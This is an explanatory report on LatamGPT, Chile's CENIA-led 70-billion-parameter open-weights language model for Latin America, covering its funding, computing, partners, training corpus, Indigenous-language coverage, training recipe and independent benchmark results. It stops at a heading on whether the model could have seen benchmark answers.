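# LatamGPT, the Chile-led open language model for Latin America and the Caribbean

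## What is LatamGPT, and who built and paid for it?

LatamGPT is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, adapted to the Spanish and Portuguese of Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project, also called LatamGPT, with universities, ministries, libraries and foundations across the region. CENIA publishes the model's files so that companies, universities or government offices can download them and build their own services, rather than offering it as a consumer chatbot. In AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), a news report on the launch, CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, suggested uses in hospitals that struggle with logistics. The Chilean firm Digevo told AFP that it planned customer-service programs for airlines and retailers.

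Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models, hosts the project's page, *LatamGPT*, which lists the language model and a much smaller tool for scoring text. Few people could run the language model at home. According to the documentation, it takes up about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory just to load, so the developers recommend several high-end chips. They also rule out its use in health, education, finance or justice without additional controls, which matters because the project's backers often mention hospitals and schools.

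### The vocabulary

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted gradually during training to improve its output. LatamGPT has about 70 billion of them. A model has open weights when anyone may download and run them under a licence. Journalists often call LatamGPT "open source", but open weights can mean less than that, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and code private.

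A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and developers measure training data by counting tokens. The corpus is the whole body of training text, and it is easy to confuse with the model. Digital Watch's *Latam-GPT signals new AI ambition in Latin America* describes LatamGPT as "a vast dataset", but the dataset is the corpus CENIA used to train the model.

CENIA built LatamGPT from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model that Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had already trained. CENIA first applied continued pretraining, which is further training on new text and adds knowledge without the expense of training a model from scratch. It then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

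A known risk of further training is catastrophic forgetting. New training changes the same weights that encode the model's old abilities, so a model can learn Peruvian history but get worse at arithmetic. Developers check for such losses with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing models.

The phrase politicians most like to use about LatamGPT is "technological sovereignty", which means roughly a country or region's ability to control the technology it depends on. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) measures sovereignty by whether a region's AI systems fit its own strategic interests, laws, cultural priorities and security needs. Others use stricter or looser standards, and much of the argument about LatamGPT depends on which standard they use.

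### From a proposal to a download

CENIA is a non-profit research centre. Its director, Álvaro Soto, divides its work into research, technology transfer and outreach in TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* (2025). LatamGPT began there as a technical proposal in 2023, according to MinCiencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the report that Chile's science ministry prepared for the incoming government in early 2026. The ministry liked the proposal because national AI policy already favoured models trained on Spanish and Indigenous languages. It took on the project and looked for money abroad.

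LatamGPT was publicly announced in February 2025, with a launch planned for June. *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* (Valverde, 2025) reported that date and described the model's abilities as comparable to those of the early ChatGPT. In June, the project held a press presentation, on the 17th, and moved the launch target to September 2025, but it missed that date too.

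President Gabriel Boric launched LatamGPT in Santiago on 10 February 2026. AFP quoted him as saying, "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu." The model was not yet available to download. AP reported that it would be released later that month, while Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT*, published a day after the ceremony, said the first version would come out in September, a date that appears to be left over from the 2025 schedule.

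The weights appeared more than three months after the February ceremony, which some accounts treat as LatamGPT's release. The model's entry on a hosting service, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), lists 29 May 2026 as the publication date. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, by the language-model researcher vgaraujov, dates the announcement to 1 June. The team updated the files on 8 June. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence governs what users may do with them.

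By then the project's political sponsors had left office. José Antonio Kast had succeeded Boric as president, and Ximena Lincolao had replaced Aldo Valle as science minister on 11 March 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ximena Lincolao*. The outgoing ministry advised its successors to see the existing funding agreement through to its end in 2026, keep opening public data to the project, check on the model's technical progress and start planning a second version.

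It is hard to establish whether the new Kast government has followed any of this. It seems to have neither visibly adopted LatamGPT nor visibly dropped it. In August, Lincolao set out her priorities for 2026–2030 to the British-Chilean chamber of commerce. The chamber's summary, BritCham Chile's *Minister Ximena Lincolao presents Chile’s 2026–2030 roadmap for science, technology and innovation* (2026), lists artificial intelligence, technology transfer, regional development, talent and international cooperation, and names supercomputing as an area for joint work with Britain. It does not list LatamGPT, but this is weak evidence of neglect, since a short summary of a speech can easily omit a small programme. There is no clear sign of a cut either. CENIA published the weights under the new government and signed an agreement with Microsoft in October.

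### The money

Most reports put the cost of LatamGPT at $550,000. Valverde gave that figure in February 2025, before the model or its main funding agreement existed, so it is better read as an initial budget than as the final cost.

The best-documented part of the funding is $250,000 from CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Under an April 2025 agreement, the science ministry commissions the work, CENIA carries it out and CAF pays. CENIA owed four products: version 1.0 of the model, a report from a committee of participating countries, a report on the region's capabilities and a final technical report. CAF had not paid the full amount by the launch. The ministry expected a compliance report in February 2026 to release the second payment.

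The remaining $300,000 or so came from CENIA's own resources. Euronews (2026) also mentions unspecified agreements with other institutions and calls CAF the main source, but by the ministry's figure CAF supplied a little under half.

No share of LatamGPT's budget can be traced to the Inter-American Development Bank. The ministry's chapter on the project in the handover report lists no money from the bank. Elsewhere, the report lists the bank as the provider of a design consultancy for a planned computing campus in Antofagasta and as the sponsor of a proposed regional supercomputing network, but neither is part of LatamGPT.

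The $550,000 budget is very small by industry standards. Alejandro Barros, who teaches industrial engineering at the University of Chile, told AFP that it gives LatamGPT "no chance" of competing with the major models. The figure probably understates the resources used, because dozens of institutions also contributed data and staff time. The Chilean outlet TVR also lists Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing provider, as a backer, but it is not clear how much its support was worth.

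The next contribution came from Microsoft, which signed a two-year memorandum of understanding with CENIA in October 2026. TeleSemana (2026) reported that the first phase provides $250,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, valid until February 2027. Microsoft also offers technical help, including from its AI for Good Lab, and the two sides plan case studies in education, health and public services. The credits match CAF's entire contribution in value, but CENIA can spend them only on Microsoft's computers and has about four months to do so. The memorandum lasts until 2028, and it is unclear how the running costs will be covered once the credits expire.

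### The computers

The first version was trained on Amazon's cloud. MinCiencia describes this training as preliminary and says that CENIA arranged it with Data Observatory, a Chilean data organisation. By October 2026 the finished model was running on Azure, which belongs to Microsoft, also an American company.

The plan was always to move LatamGPT's computing to Chile. The University of Tarapacá, in the northern port of Arica, is to host a computing centre with 12 nodes of eight Nvidia H200 AI chips each, or 96 chips in total. The ministry expected that gradually moving to these chips would lower costs and build national skills.

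Reports give different prices for the 12 nodes. In February 2026, IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) gave $4.5 million and Euronews gave close to $5 million. An earlier interview with Soto, which survives in a repost as celebsover50.pages.dev's *Latam-GPT*, projected $10 million. The larger figure may include buildings or running costs, but that is a guess.

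In a report written around the time of the launch, ministry officials said LatamGPT had been trained on Amazon's infrastructure and described what the Tarapacá equipment would allow "when it enters operation". The press then expected the machine in the first half of 2026. Their account contradicts some of the publicity, including a June 2025 statement by Marca Chile (2025), the country's promotion agency, that LatamGPT "is trained" at centres such as Tarapacá.

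The Arica machine does not seem to have arrived. On 6 December 2026 the radio station Cooperativa broadcast an interview with David Laroze, a researcher at Tarapacá. The programme notes, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026), describe its subject as the project "to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica. This one-line description is weak evidence and does not mention LatamGPT, but nobody would normally describe a working centre that way. Together with the ministry's report, it makes it very unlikely that the Arica machine trained any part of the published model.

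Two other Chilean supercomputing projects are easy to mistake for this one. Inria Chile (2025), the local arm of a French research institute, describes a centre in Santiago and another in Viña del Mar, with a total of 14 billion pesos in public funding. The Santiago project is especially easy to confuse because CENIA and the University of Tarapacá both belong to its consortium. Neither project had received its funds or begun work when the science ministry wrote its handover report, so neither could have been used to train the first version of LatamGPT.

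### How large a model, and how many partners

The published numbers for LatamGPT's size and membership vary a good deal, mostly because they count different things at different times.

| Figure | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 billion parameters | November 2025 | Brookings | The model then in development |
| 50–70 billion parameters | Early 2026 | MinCiencia | Variants under consideration |
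| 71 billion parameters | June 2026 | Hugging Face | The published model, usually rounded to 70 billion |
| More than 30 institutions | November 2025 | Brookings | Sources of text |
| 30 institutions | February 2026 | AP | Collaborators of CENIA |
| More than 60 institutions | February 2026 | IntelliNews | Supporters of the project |
| 65 alliances | February 2026 | TVR | Formal partnerships |
| 41 agreements | Early 2026 | MinCiencia | Signed deals for data and technical work |
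| About 60 institutions | October 2026 | TeleSemana | Participants in building the model |
| 8 countries | February 2026 | AFP | Examples of where contributors are based |
| 15 countries | Early 2026 | MinCiencia | Homes of collaborating institutions |
| Chile and 15 others | February 2026 | Latin America Reports | Participating countries |

LatamGPT has about 70 billion parameters, which anyone can confirm by inspecting its files. The 50 billion figure comes from an earlier plan.

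The ministry counted 41 signed agreements with institutions, 30 alliances still under negotiation and 7 that had gone inactive. These add up to 78, which may be where claims of more than 75 partners come from. The 41 signed agreements are the best measure of how many institutions had committed by the launch.

The best-supported number of countries with partners in the project is 15. AFP's report named eight, but these were not meant as a full list. The figure of 20 in some 2025 coverage seems to count countries whose documents are in the corpus, whether or not they have a partner in the project.

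Fewer countries have given the project formal government backing. Brazil signed a memorandum with Chile in April 2025, followed by the Dominican Republic in October, Peru in November, Costa Rica in December and Panama on 5 February 2026. Mexico signed only a letter of intent. The ministry counts Colombia as a signatory in its text, but its table of agreements lists that signature, due on the day of the launch, as "possible". Argentina has contributing institutions but no government memorandum on the list.

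MinCiencia advised setting up a committee of participating countries, with a say over priorities and expansion, once at least four had signed. The ministry's table lists Costa Rica as the fourth, on 18 December 2025, but the handover report still treats the committee as something to be formed. When LatamGPT launched, it had contributors in 15 countries, but the agreement that funded it gave the formal roles to a Chilean ministry, a Chilean research centre and a development bank.

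## What data went into LatamGPT, and does it cover Indigenous languages?

CENIA mainly wanted text from its partners, because its staff kept finding that commercial chatbots gave poor answers about the region. Alexandra García, who manages data and partnerships for LatamGPT, once asked a chatbot how people eat sopaipillas in Chile. They are fried discs of pumpkin dough, and Chileans usually have them with mustard, chilli sauce or syrup. García recalled in The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* that the chatbot gave her a recipe for fried bread with honey. When CENIA's engineers asked ChatGPT for the most recent notable Chilean books, it offered little besides Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973, and some of the titles did not exist, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. By mid-2025 the major chatbots had improved enough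 to also name Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso, though neither is a recent author.

### Why regional words are rare

Omar Florez, the Peruvian researcher who led LatamGPT's pretraining, explained the cause at a conference in Lima. His slides, *Latam GPT* (2026), start with Zipf's law, the observation that a few words make up most of any large body of text while most words rarely occur. Latin American names and dialect terms are among the rare words in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. When a word appears only a few times in training, the model's weights are seldom corrected for it.

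Adding more of the same web text does little to raise the share of rarer words, because the common words increase too, so the developers have to change the mix of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, while LatamGPT's corpus has about 300 billion, so a single document from a Peruvian library makes up a share of LatamGPT's corpus about fifty times larger than it would of Llama 3.1's.

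The usual estimates of the gap come from the project itself. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) attributes to LatamGPT's promoters the estimate that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%. Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026) gives 2–3% for the two languages. Neither cites a study, and the true share varies by model, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates. They also don't account for where the text comes from. Much of the Spanish text about Latin America comes from Spain or is translated from English, as Context points out, so a model could be trained on a great deal of Spanish and still have very little information about Paraguay.

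### Collecting the text

*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), which CENIA produces with the UN's economic commission for the region, gives the fullest account of how the data was collected. It describes CENIA staff going "door to door" with requests for data. They began with CENIA's existing contacts, including a Uruguayan digital-rights group, an Argentine foundation, three Mexican research centres and the council of Chilean university rectors. The original target was 100 gigabytes, and the team had more than 900 in under a year.

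Florez also presented the project to the science committee of Peru's Congress in 2025, hoping to add data from Peruvian institutions. His slides list universities, national libraries and congresses as sources, many of which web crawlers had not yet reached. Brookings gives court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks as examples. A data team filters the documents, removes duplicates and personal details, and labels each text by place and topic.

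This work is slow, and it may have cost more than the usually cited $550,000. Soto and colleagues put the total investment in LatamGPT at close to $3 million, more than five times as much, but they don't break that figure down, so the gap is hard to explain.

CENIA also added synthetic (computer-generated) text. Gabriela Arriagada, who heads the project's ethics team, told AP that its purpose was to address underrepresented areas. It remains unclear how much of this text there is and which model generated it. Both matter because a model with little information about Honduran festivals, for example, will not produce reliable text about them unless it is given good source material. Without that material, the synthetic text could add mistakes on the topics that have the fewest real documents.

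### Did CENIA have permission?

García told The World that the project uses all its data with explicit permission, but was probably describing the data from partners, who signed agreements. The claim is plausible for that data but hard to believe of everything the team collected. Soto and colleagues report García's count of about 200 billion tokens from partners, and 4.5 trillion once web and "collaborative" data are included. Florez also discusses Common Crawl in Spanish, Portuguese and English in slides explaining the training data, and web crawls are made without asking every site owner for permission.

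Even then, an agreement may not settle the copyright question, because a library can hand over a digital copy of a novel without owning the copyright in it. Datysoc, the Uruguayan group, advises the project on these issues, and its head, the lawyer Patricia Díaz, acknowledges the legal uncertainty. She says most copyright laws in the region have serious limitations, with Cuba's an exception, and that international discussions are under way on solutions that include fair payment for the use of data. The project can reduce the risk by building on text that already carries a free licence, as it did with a dataset it released in late 2024.

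No copyright suit or data-protection complaint against LatamGPT seems to have surfaced. To address privacy concerns, the project relies on anonymisation, which removes or alters personal data so that readers cannot identify anyone. Court decisions would be an obvious place to check how well this works, because they are full of names, addresses and family disputes, but outsiders cannot do so without seeing the corpus.

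### How big is the corpus?

People often quote the figures for LatamGPT's data together, as if they described one collection.

| Figure | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 billion tokens | Context | The first version's data as of mid-2025 |
| Over 900 gigabytes, or about 200 billion tokens | Soto and colleagues | Text from partners |
| 2.6 million documents | Rivero | Documents from partners |
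| Over 8 terabytes | Soto and colleagues | Everything gathered, including web text |
| Over 1 billion documents | Soto and colleagues | Everything processed, including web pages |
| 4.5 trillion tokens | Soto and colleagues | Partner, web and collaborative data |
| About 297 billion tokens | Hugging Face | Corpus 1.0, the text used for continued pretraining |

Some arithmetic helps to sort these out. García's rule of thumb is that a Spanish token is about four characters, which makes 200 billion tokens roughly 800 gigabytes, close to the 900 that the partners supplied. By the same rule Corpus 1.0 comes to about 1.2 terabytes. So the 8 terabytes in nearly every news report is several times more text than CENIA used for continued pretraining. (The 4.5 trillion tokens would need about 18 terabytes, so that figure must come from a different count or a different date.)

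The 2.6 million documents do not match the 8 terabytes either, because each would have to average about three million characters, or five 300-page books. If they made up only the partners' 900 gigabytes, the average would be about half a book, which is believable for a mixture of theses, reports and court records. This suggests that the 2.6 million covers only what partners contributed, but CENIA has not explained the count.

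By the project's count, Brazil has 685,000 of those documents, Mexico 385,000, Spain 325,000, Colombia 220,000 and Argentina 210,000. Together these five countries account for about 70% of the total. Spain's third place is odd for a corpus meant to correct the dominance of text from outside the region. Document counts can mislead, because a one-page decree counts the same as a long book.

The model's documentation on Hugging Face lists 20 countries covered by Corpus 1.0. Spain is not among them, and it is unclear whether CENIA left out documents from Spain or just did not list the country. The only Caribbean entries are Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico, a US territory. Haiti is missing, and so are Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the rest of the English-speaking Caribbean, even though English is one of LatamGPT's three supported languages. This is a large gap for a project that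 describes itself as serving "Latin America and the Caribbean". The list also gives no token counts, so a country could appear on it with very little text.

### Wayra and Copuchat

The team built a small program called Wayra to sort text at this scale. It estimates perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a passage. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, the formula is:

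perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is high for garbled text and low for repetitive text. Developers use these scores to remove junk or to order training text from easy to hard, a method called curriculum learning.

Calculating perplexity with a full language model is slow, so the team trained Wayra, a model with 55 million parameters, to approximate the scores of a Llama model with one billion. *WayraPPL* reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two models' scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Wayra could score 100 million documents in 0.94 days, compared with 10.3 days for the larger model, and needed a quarter of the memory. Ordering the training text by Wayra's scores also gave better results for the computing used than sorting by length or filtering with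 simple word-sequence statistics.

The paper's speeds are more trustworthy than those on LatamGPT's download page, *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M*. That page lists a speed of 50,000 samples a second but also a time of about two hours for 100,000 examples, which would take two seconds at that speed. Although Wayra appears next to LatamGPT on the project's page, Florez's Hugging Face profile lists a version of Wayra from August 2025, almost ten months before LatamGPT's weights were released.

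Wayra learned from a Llama model, which gives high perplexity to Chilean slang and Bolivian place names because they are rare in its training data, which is also why CENIA wanted them. A strict perplexity cutoff would therefore risk discarding useful regional text. Using the scores only to order the text avoids this, and Florez's slides recommend perplexity for curriculum learning, but it is not clear what cutoff, if any, CENIA applied to Corpus 1.0.

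The team collected questions from Latin American users for six months through Copuchat, a public chat site. After cleaning and filtering, 2,000 questions and answers remained. Florez's slides list them as the material for Trueque, one of LatamGPT's benchmarks, not as training text. The distinction matters because a model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well by memorizing the answers.

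### Can anyone inspect the data?

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that CENIA has published Corpus 1.0. The documentation on Hugging Face listed the dataset, a catalogue of sources and a technical report as coming "soon", with a placeholder where the dataset's link should be. The catalogue does not seem to have appeared either. Florez's slides nevertheless list the training dataset among LatamGPT's open-source parts.

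The project did publish an earlier, different dataset, probably the late-2024 release that Díaz had in mind. According to its Hugging Face page, the team had Llama 3.1 70B grade 550,000 samples of existing text for educational quality. The team then used those grades to train a program that needs less computing power, which scored the rest of the text from 0 to 5 so that the best could be kept. The dataset is useful to other developers, but it contains filtered versions of text that was already available. The court records and library holdings that make LatamGPT distinctive are in the corpus that nobody outside the project can check.

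### Indigenous languages

LatamGPT 1.0 does not support any Indigenous language. Its Hugging Face documentation lists Spanish, Portuguese and English, and warns of limited performance in other languages.

When LatamGPT launched in February 2026, its developers still only planned to include Indigenous-language text, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Latin America Reports named Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, and Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people, as the first two languages planned. CENIA's own description, in the index by Soto and colleagues, also mentions only an intention to include such text. Brookings, however, wrote in November 2025 that the training corpus includes Indigenous languages, discussed Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun, and described the corpus as spanning more than 1,500 languages.

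CENIA's account deserves more weight here, since it had every reason to advertise any coverage of Indigenous languages. The confusion may come from the list of topics in the corpus, which includes "Indigenous peoples" and "dialects and languages". A Spanish-language history of the Mapuche can teach a model about them without teaching it to write Mapudungun. Corpus 1.0 may well include some passages in Indigenous languages from archives or web pages, but that would be far from enough to support those languages.

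Brookings is more convincing on why Indigenous languages are hard to support. Quechua builds long words by adding one ending after another, and a model that splits words badly loses some of their meaning. LatamGPT is adapted from Llama and inherits its way of splitting words, so adding Quechua text would not by itself remove the problem.

CENIA has worked on Rapa Nui and Mapudungun in a translation project that is separate from LatamGPT and began in 2023. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, and its foundation funded the project. According to the Internet Society's *From Rapa Nui to South America*, CENIA extended an existing open-source translation engine, worked with anthropologists and local institutions, and showed the translation tools to native speakers and learners, whose comments it collected for later improvements. It released the code under an open licence.

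Jackeline Rapu, who leads the Rapa Nui Language Academy, supports the project and described the language as "in crisis". Rapu told Context that few fluent speakers remain and that the digital archive helps young people reconnect with the language. *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America*, from Lewis & Clark, an American college, adds that the aim is for the communities to take ownership of the tools and design their own learning materials. These accounts are good evidence of cooperation on Easter Island but weaker evidence about consent in general, because none sets out the terms on which speakers contributed their language, and the Rapa Nui academy cannot speak for the Mapuche. They also give no accuracy scores for the translators.

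There is little evidence that CENIA has done similar work on Quechua, Guaraní or Aymara, though each has more than a million speakers and Rapa Nui has at most a few thousand. Starting with languages spoken in Chile is understandable for a Chilean centre, but it so far leaves out most speakers of the region's Indigenous languages.

Collecting more text from the same kinds of partners would not necessarily improve coverage of Indigenous languages. Ulises Mejías, who studies digital inequality at the State University of New York, warned in The World that even regional projects can unintentionally erase communities that rarely appear in the media or academia. CENIA lists Indigenous communities among its sources, and some of its material is transcribed oral history, but universities, libraries and congresses mostly hold written records that institutions chose to keep. CENIA's general manager has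 conceded that meaningful representation of the region's full diversity "will likely take at least a decade", according to Brookings.

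## How was LatamGPT trained, and how well does it perform?

CENIA's team started from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. According to Omar Florez's slides, the fullest account of the later training, the team continued pretraining in two phases. The first used about 240 billion tokens of general text, and the second used about 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material. The total, about 300 billion tokens, is close to the size of the 297-billion-token corpus.

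This order follows a recipe from the chip company Nvidia. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) trained an existing 15-billion-parameter model on another 300 billion tokens. Its average score on four tests had been 48.9. Training on more of the old text raised the score to 51.5, adding question-and-answer text throughout raised it to 53.4, and saving the questions and answers for the last 50 billion tokens raised it to 54.3. The researchers suspected that new kinds of text can destabilise a model early in the run, when the learning rate is high. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights, and developers usually lower it as training goes on.

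Florez's slides also list a 9–16% gain in average accuracy from continued pretraining. This range appears to come from Parmar and colleagues, not from tests of LatamGPT. Both numbers match their results, a 9% gain over continuing with the old text and a 16% gain over the original model after a trillion extra tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning came next. The model's documentation on Hugging Face describes examples of instructions, conversations and language tasks, but doesn't give the number of examples. The slides list a further stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better answer in each pair. The documentation mentions only continued pretraining and fine-tuning, so version 1.0 was probably trained without this stage.

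### Why not start from scratch?

Florez estimated that adapting Llama would cost $360,000, compared with $1.2 million to train a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. These are rough figures. Training from scratch would take 6.7 times as much computing but cost only 3.3 times as much, so the two estimates can't be based on the same price per chip.

The comparison also understates the advantage of adapting Llama. A new model trained on 2 trillion tokens would have had less than a seventh of the text used to train Llama, and would probably have been much weaker overall. Training on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did, would have taken about 50 times the computing of LatamGPT's continued pretraining, far beyond the project's budget.

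### How long did the training take?

A common rule puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the parameters times the tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. For LatamGPT this gives:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 1.26 × 10²³ operations

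The slides convert this into six days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Six days is 518,400 seconds, so each chip would need a speed of:

1.26 × 10²³ ÷ (128 × 518,400) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

That is very close to the figure Nvidia advertises for the H200, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. But that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the numbers in a calculation and that ordinary training does not use. Without sparsity, the limit is about half as high.

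In practice, training runs well below even that limit, partly because the chips have to wait for each other. A 70-billion-parameter model is too large to train on one chip, so the team's design splits its layers across the eight chips in a machine and spreads the remaining load over many machines. According to the slides, data moves at 900 gigabytes a second between chips in the same machine, but only 50 to 100 between machines.

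NVIDIA's account of training a 172-billion-parameter Japanese model gives a more realistic speed. Each H100 chip, which has less memory than the H200 but the same peak speed, ran at about 400 trillion operations a second, and at about 550 trillion after a switch to mostly 8-bit arithmetic. Swallow, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 3.3 70B, is an even closer comparison. *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow* (Fujii, 2025) reports that 256 H100s took 16 days and 6 hours to process 314 billion tokens. By the same formula, each chip averaged about 367 trillion operations a second.

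| Assumed speed per chip, in trillions of operations a second | Days on 128 chips | Days on 256 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,980 (H200 headline figure) | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 990 (16-bit limit without sparsity) | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 550 (NVIDIA, mostly 8-bit) | 21 | 10 |
| 400 (NVIDIA, 16-bit) | 28 | 14 |
| 367 (Fujii's run) | 31 | 16 |

The six-day figure probably comes from the first row. The same method gives 38.4 days for the from-scratch plan, close to the 39 listed in the slides. CENIA does not seem to have published a recorded training time, so six days is best treated as a theoretical minimum. The run more likely took a month on 128 chips or about two weeks on 256. The slides list "128/256" chips, while a notice for one of Florez's talks, UCSP's *Omar U. Florez*, mentions a cluster of 256.

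The cost estimate of $360,000 also fits a longer run better. A six-day run on 128 chips would cost nearly $20 per chip-hour, which is very expensive. At Swallow's speed, the cost would be just under $4 per chip-hour, a more normal rental price.

### What the model forgot

The LatamGPT team saw catastrophic forgetting in their own work. Florez's slides report a fall from 73% to 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. With four options per question, guessing alone would score 25%, so the drop is larger than it looks. *La Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models in Spanish and the other languages of Spain, adjusts for guessing with a formula that Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025), in *La Leaderboard*, set out:

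adjusted score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (maximum score − guessing score)

By this measure, the model's score fell from 64% to about 51%. The slides present the fall as a problem and then cover remedies, so the lower score probably comes from a trial run rather than the published model.

One remedy was a lower learning rate. This protects old knowledge, but if the rate is too low, the model learns little about Latin America. The slides compare runs at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The highest rate is two-thirds of the 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ the slides give for Llama's original training. Parmar and colleagues instead advise starting from the much lower rate at which the original training ended.

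The other remedy was replay, which mixed familiar kinds of material (science, technology and mathematics) back into the new text. Training corrects the weights only for mistakes on the current text, so without replay nothing repairs the damage to old subjects. Both slower runs used replay, so the comparison can't show how much each remedy helped. Another slide lists even lower learning rates, around 10⁻⁷, and it is unclear which settings produced the published weights.

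By contrast, Parmar and colleagues' model improved on MMLU, from 59.3 to 63.8, after training on 300 billion more tokens, but most of the new text came from the same sources as the old. They warned that their results might not carry over to very different settings, and LatamGPT's corpus of Latin American libraries and court records is very different from theirs.

Swallow's training also involved a change of language. According to Fujii's figures, about 30% of the training text was English, code or mathematics. The project's own page, *Swallow LLM*, reports a loss of only 0.8 points in arithmetic but 14 in writing code. The loss in code had been more than 20 points until the team used a language model to clean up the code in the training data. So replay can work, but its quality matters a great deal. CENIA has not published what share of LatamGPT's corpus was replay.

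### CHOCLO and Trueque

General tests like MMLU contain little about Latin America, so the project made two benchmarks. CHOCLO, named after a kind of Andean maize, comes from Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as links between things, such as a dish and its country of origin. A program can turn such a link into a question with a known answer. The team started from popular people, places and things connected to the region. The slides give 200,000 questions, while the version tested in June had 104,847.

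Trueque ("barter") uses questions collected through Copuchat, and its first public version has 500 of them. These questions are closer to what people want to know, though they come only from people who chose to try a Latin American chatbot. CHOCLO is about 200 times larger but leans towards facts that fit easily in a database.

### How well does it do?

CENIA released the weights without any benchmark scores. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of official scores for the published model or of the promised technical report. Florez's slides include charts comparing models on the project's benchmarks, but they give too little detail about the method to substitute for a proper evaluation.

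The best evidence on LatamGPT's performance comes from *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. Vladimir Araujo, a researcher who publishes as vgaraujov, ran the tests himself and reported them there in June 2026. No later independent evaluation seems to have appeared. Araujo worked outside the project, but he knows some of the people behind it and wrote a 2021 paper with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto.

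He compared LatamGPT with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, and with newer models less than half its size, including Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| Test, in Spanish | Questions | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| Trueque | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, academic knowledge and reasoning | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
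| MGSM, school mathematics | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| EQ-Bench, understanding emotions | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 |

LatamGPT came first on CHOCLO by a small margin but was clearly last of these three on the general tests. It also beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on both regional benchmarks and lost to it on the three general tests in the table. LatamGPT and Llama scored about the same on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, at 51.2 and 50.4. Araujo set aside Gemma's HeadQA score because it was below chance, which suggests a fault in the test setup.

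GPT-5.4-mini, another language model, judged whether each answer on CHOCLO and Trueque meant the same as the reference answer. CHOCLO's own scoring method also uses word overlap and a numerical measure of similarity, so Araujo's scores are useful for comparing the models but are not official. He ran nearly every test only once, and he switched off the step-by-step reasoning modes of Gemma and Qwen, which may have lowered their scores. None of the tests was in Portuguese, so there is no comparable evidence on how well LatamGPT handles Brazil's main language.

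### Are the small leads real?

On Trueque, LatamGPT's lead over Llama is 2.6 points, or 13 questions out of 500. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p of correct answers out of n questions. For the difference between the two models it is:

√(0.542 × 0.458/500 + 0.516 × 0.484/500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

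The lead is smaller than one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The standard error formula assumes the two sets of answers are independent, although both models answered the same questions. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but even then the lead would pass the usual threshold only if the models differed on fewer than about 44 of the 500 questions, which would be surprisingly few. Gemma's 12.8-point lead over LatamGPT is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

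On CHOCLO the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, so LatamGPT's 1.9-point lead is about nine standard errors. Many CHOCLO questions probably concern the same people and places, so the benchmark is equivalent to a smaller number of independent questions. Even if that number were only a tenth of the total, the lead would still be nearly three standard errors.

The lead is therefore real but not large. LatamGPT got about 2,000 more questions right than Llama out of nearly 105,000. It led at every level of difficulty, by 2.7 points on easy questions but only 1.3 on hard ones, where one might have expected the regional corpus to help most.

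### Could LatamGPT have seen the answers?

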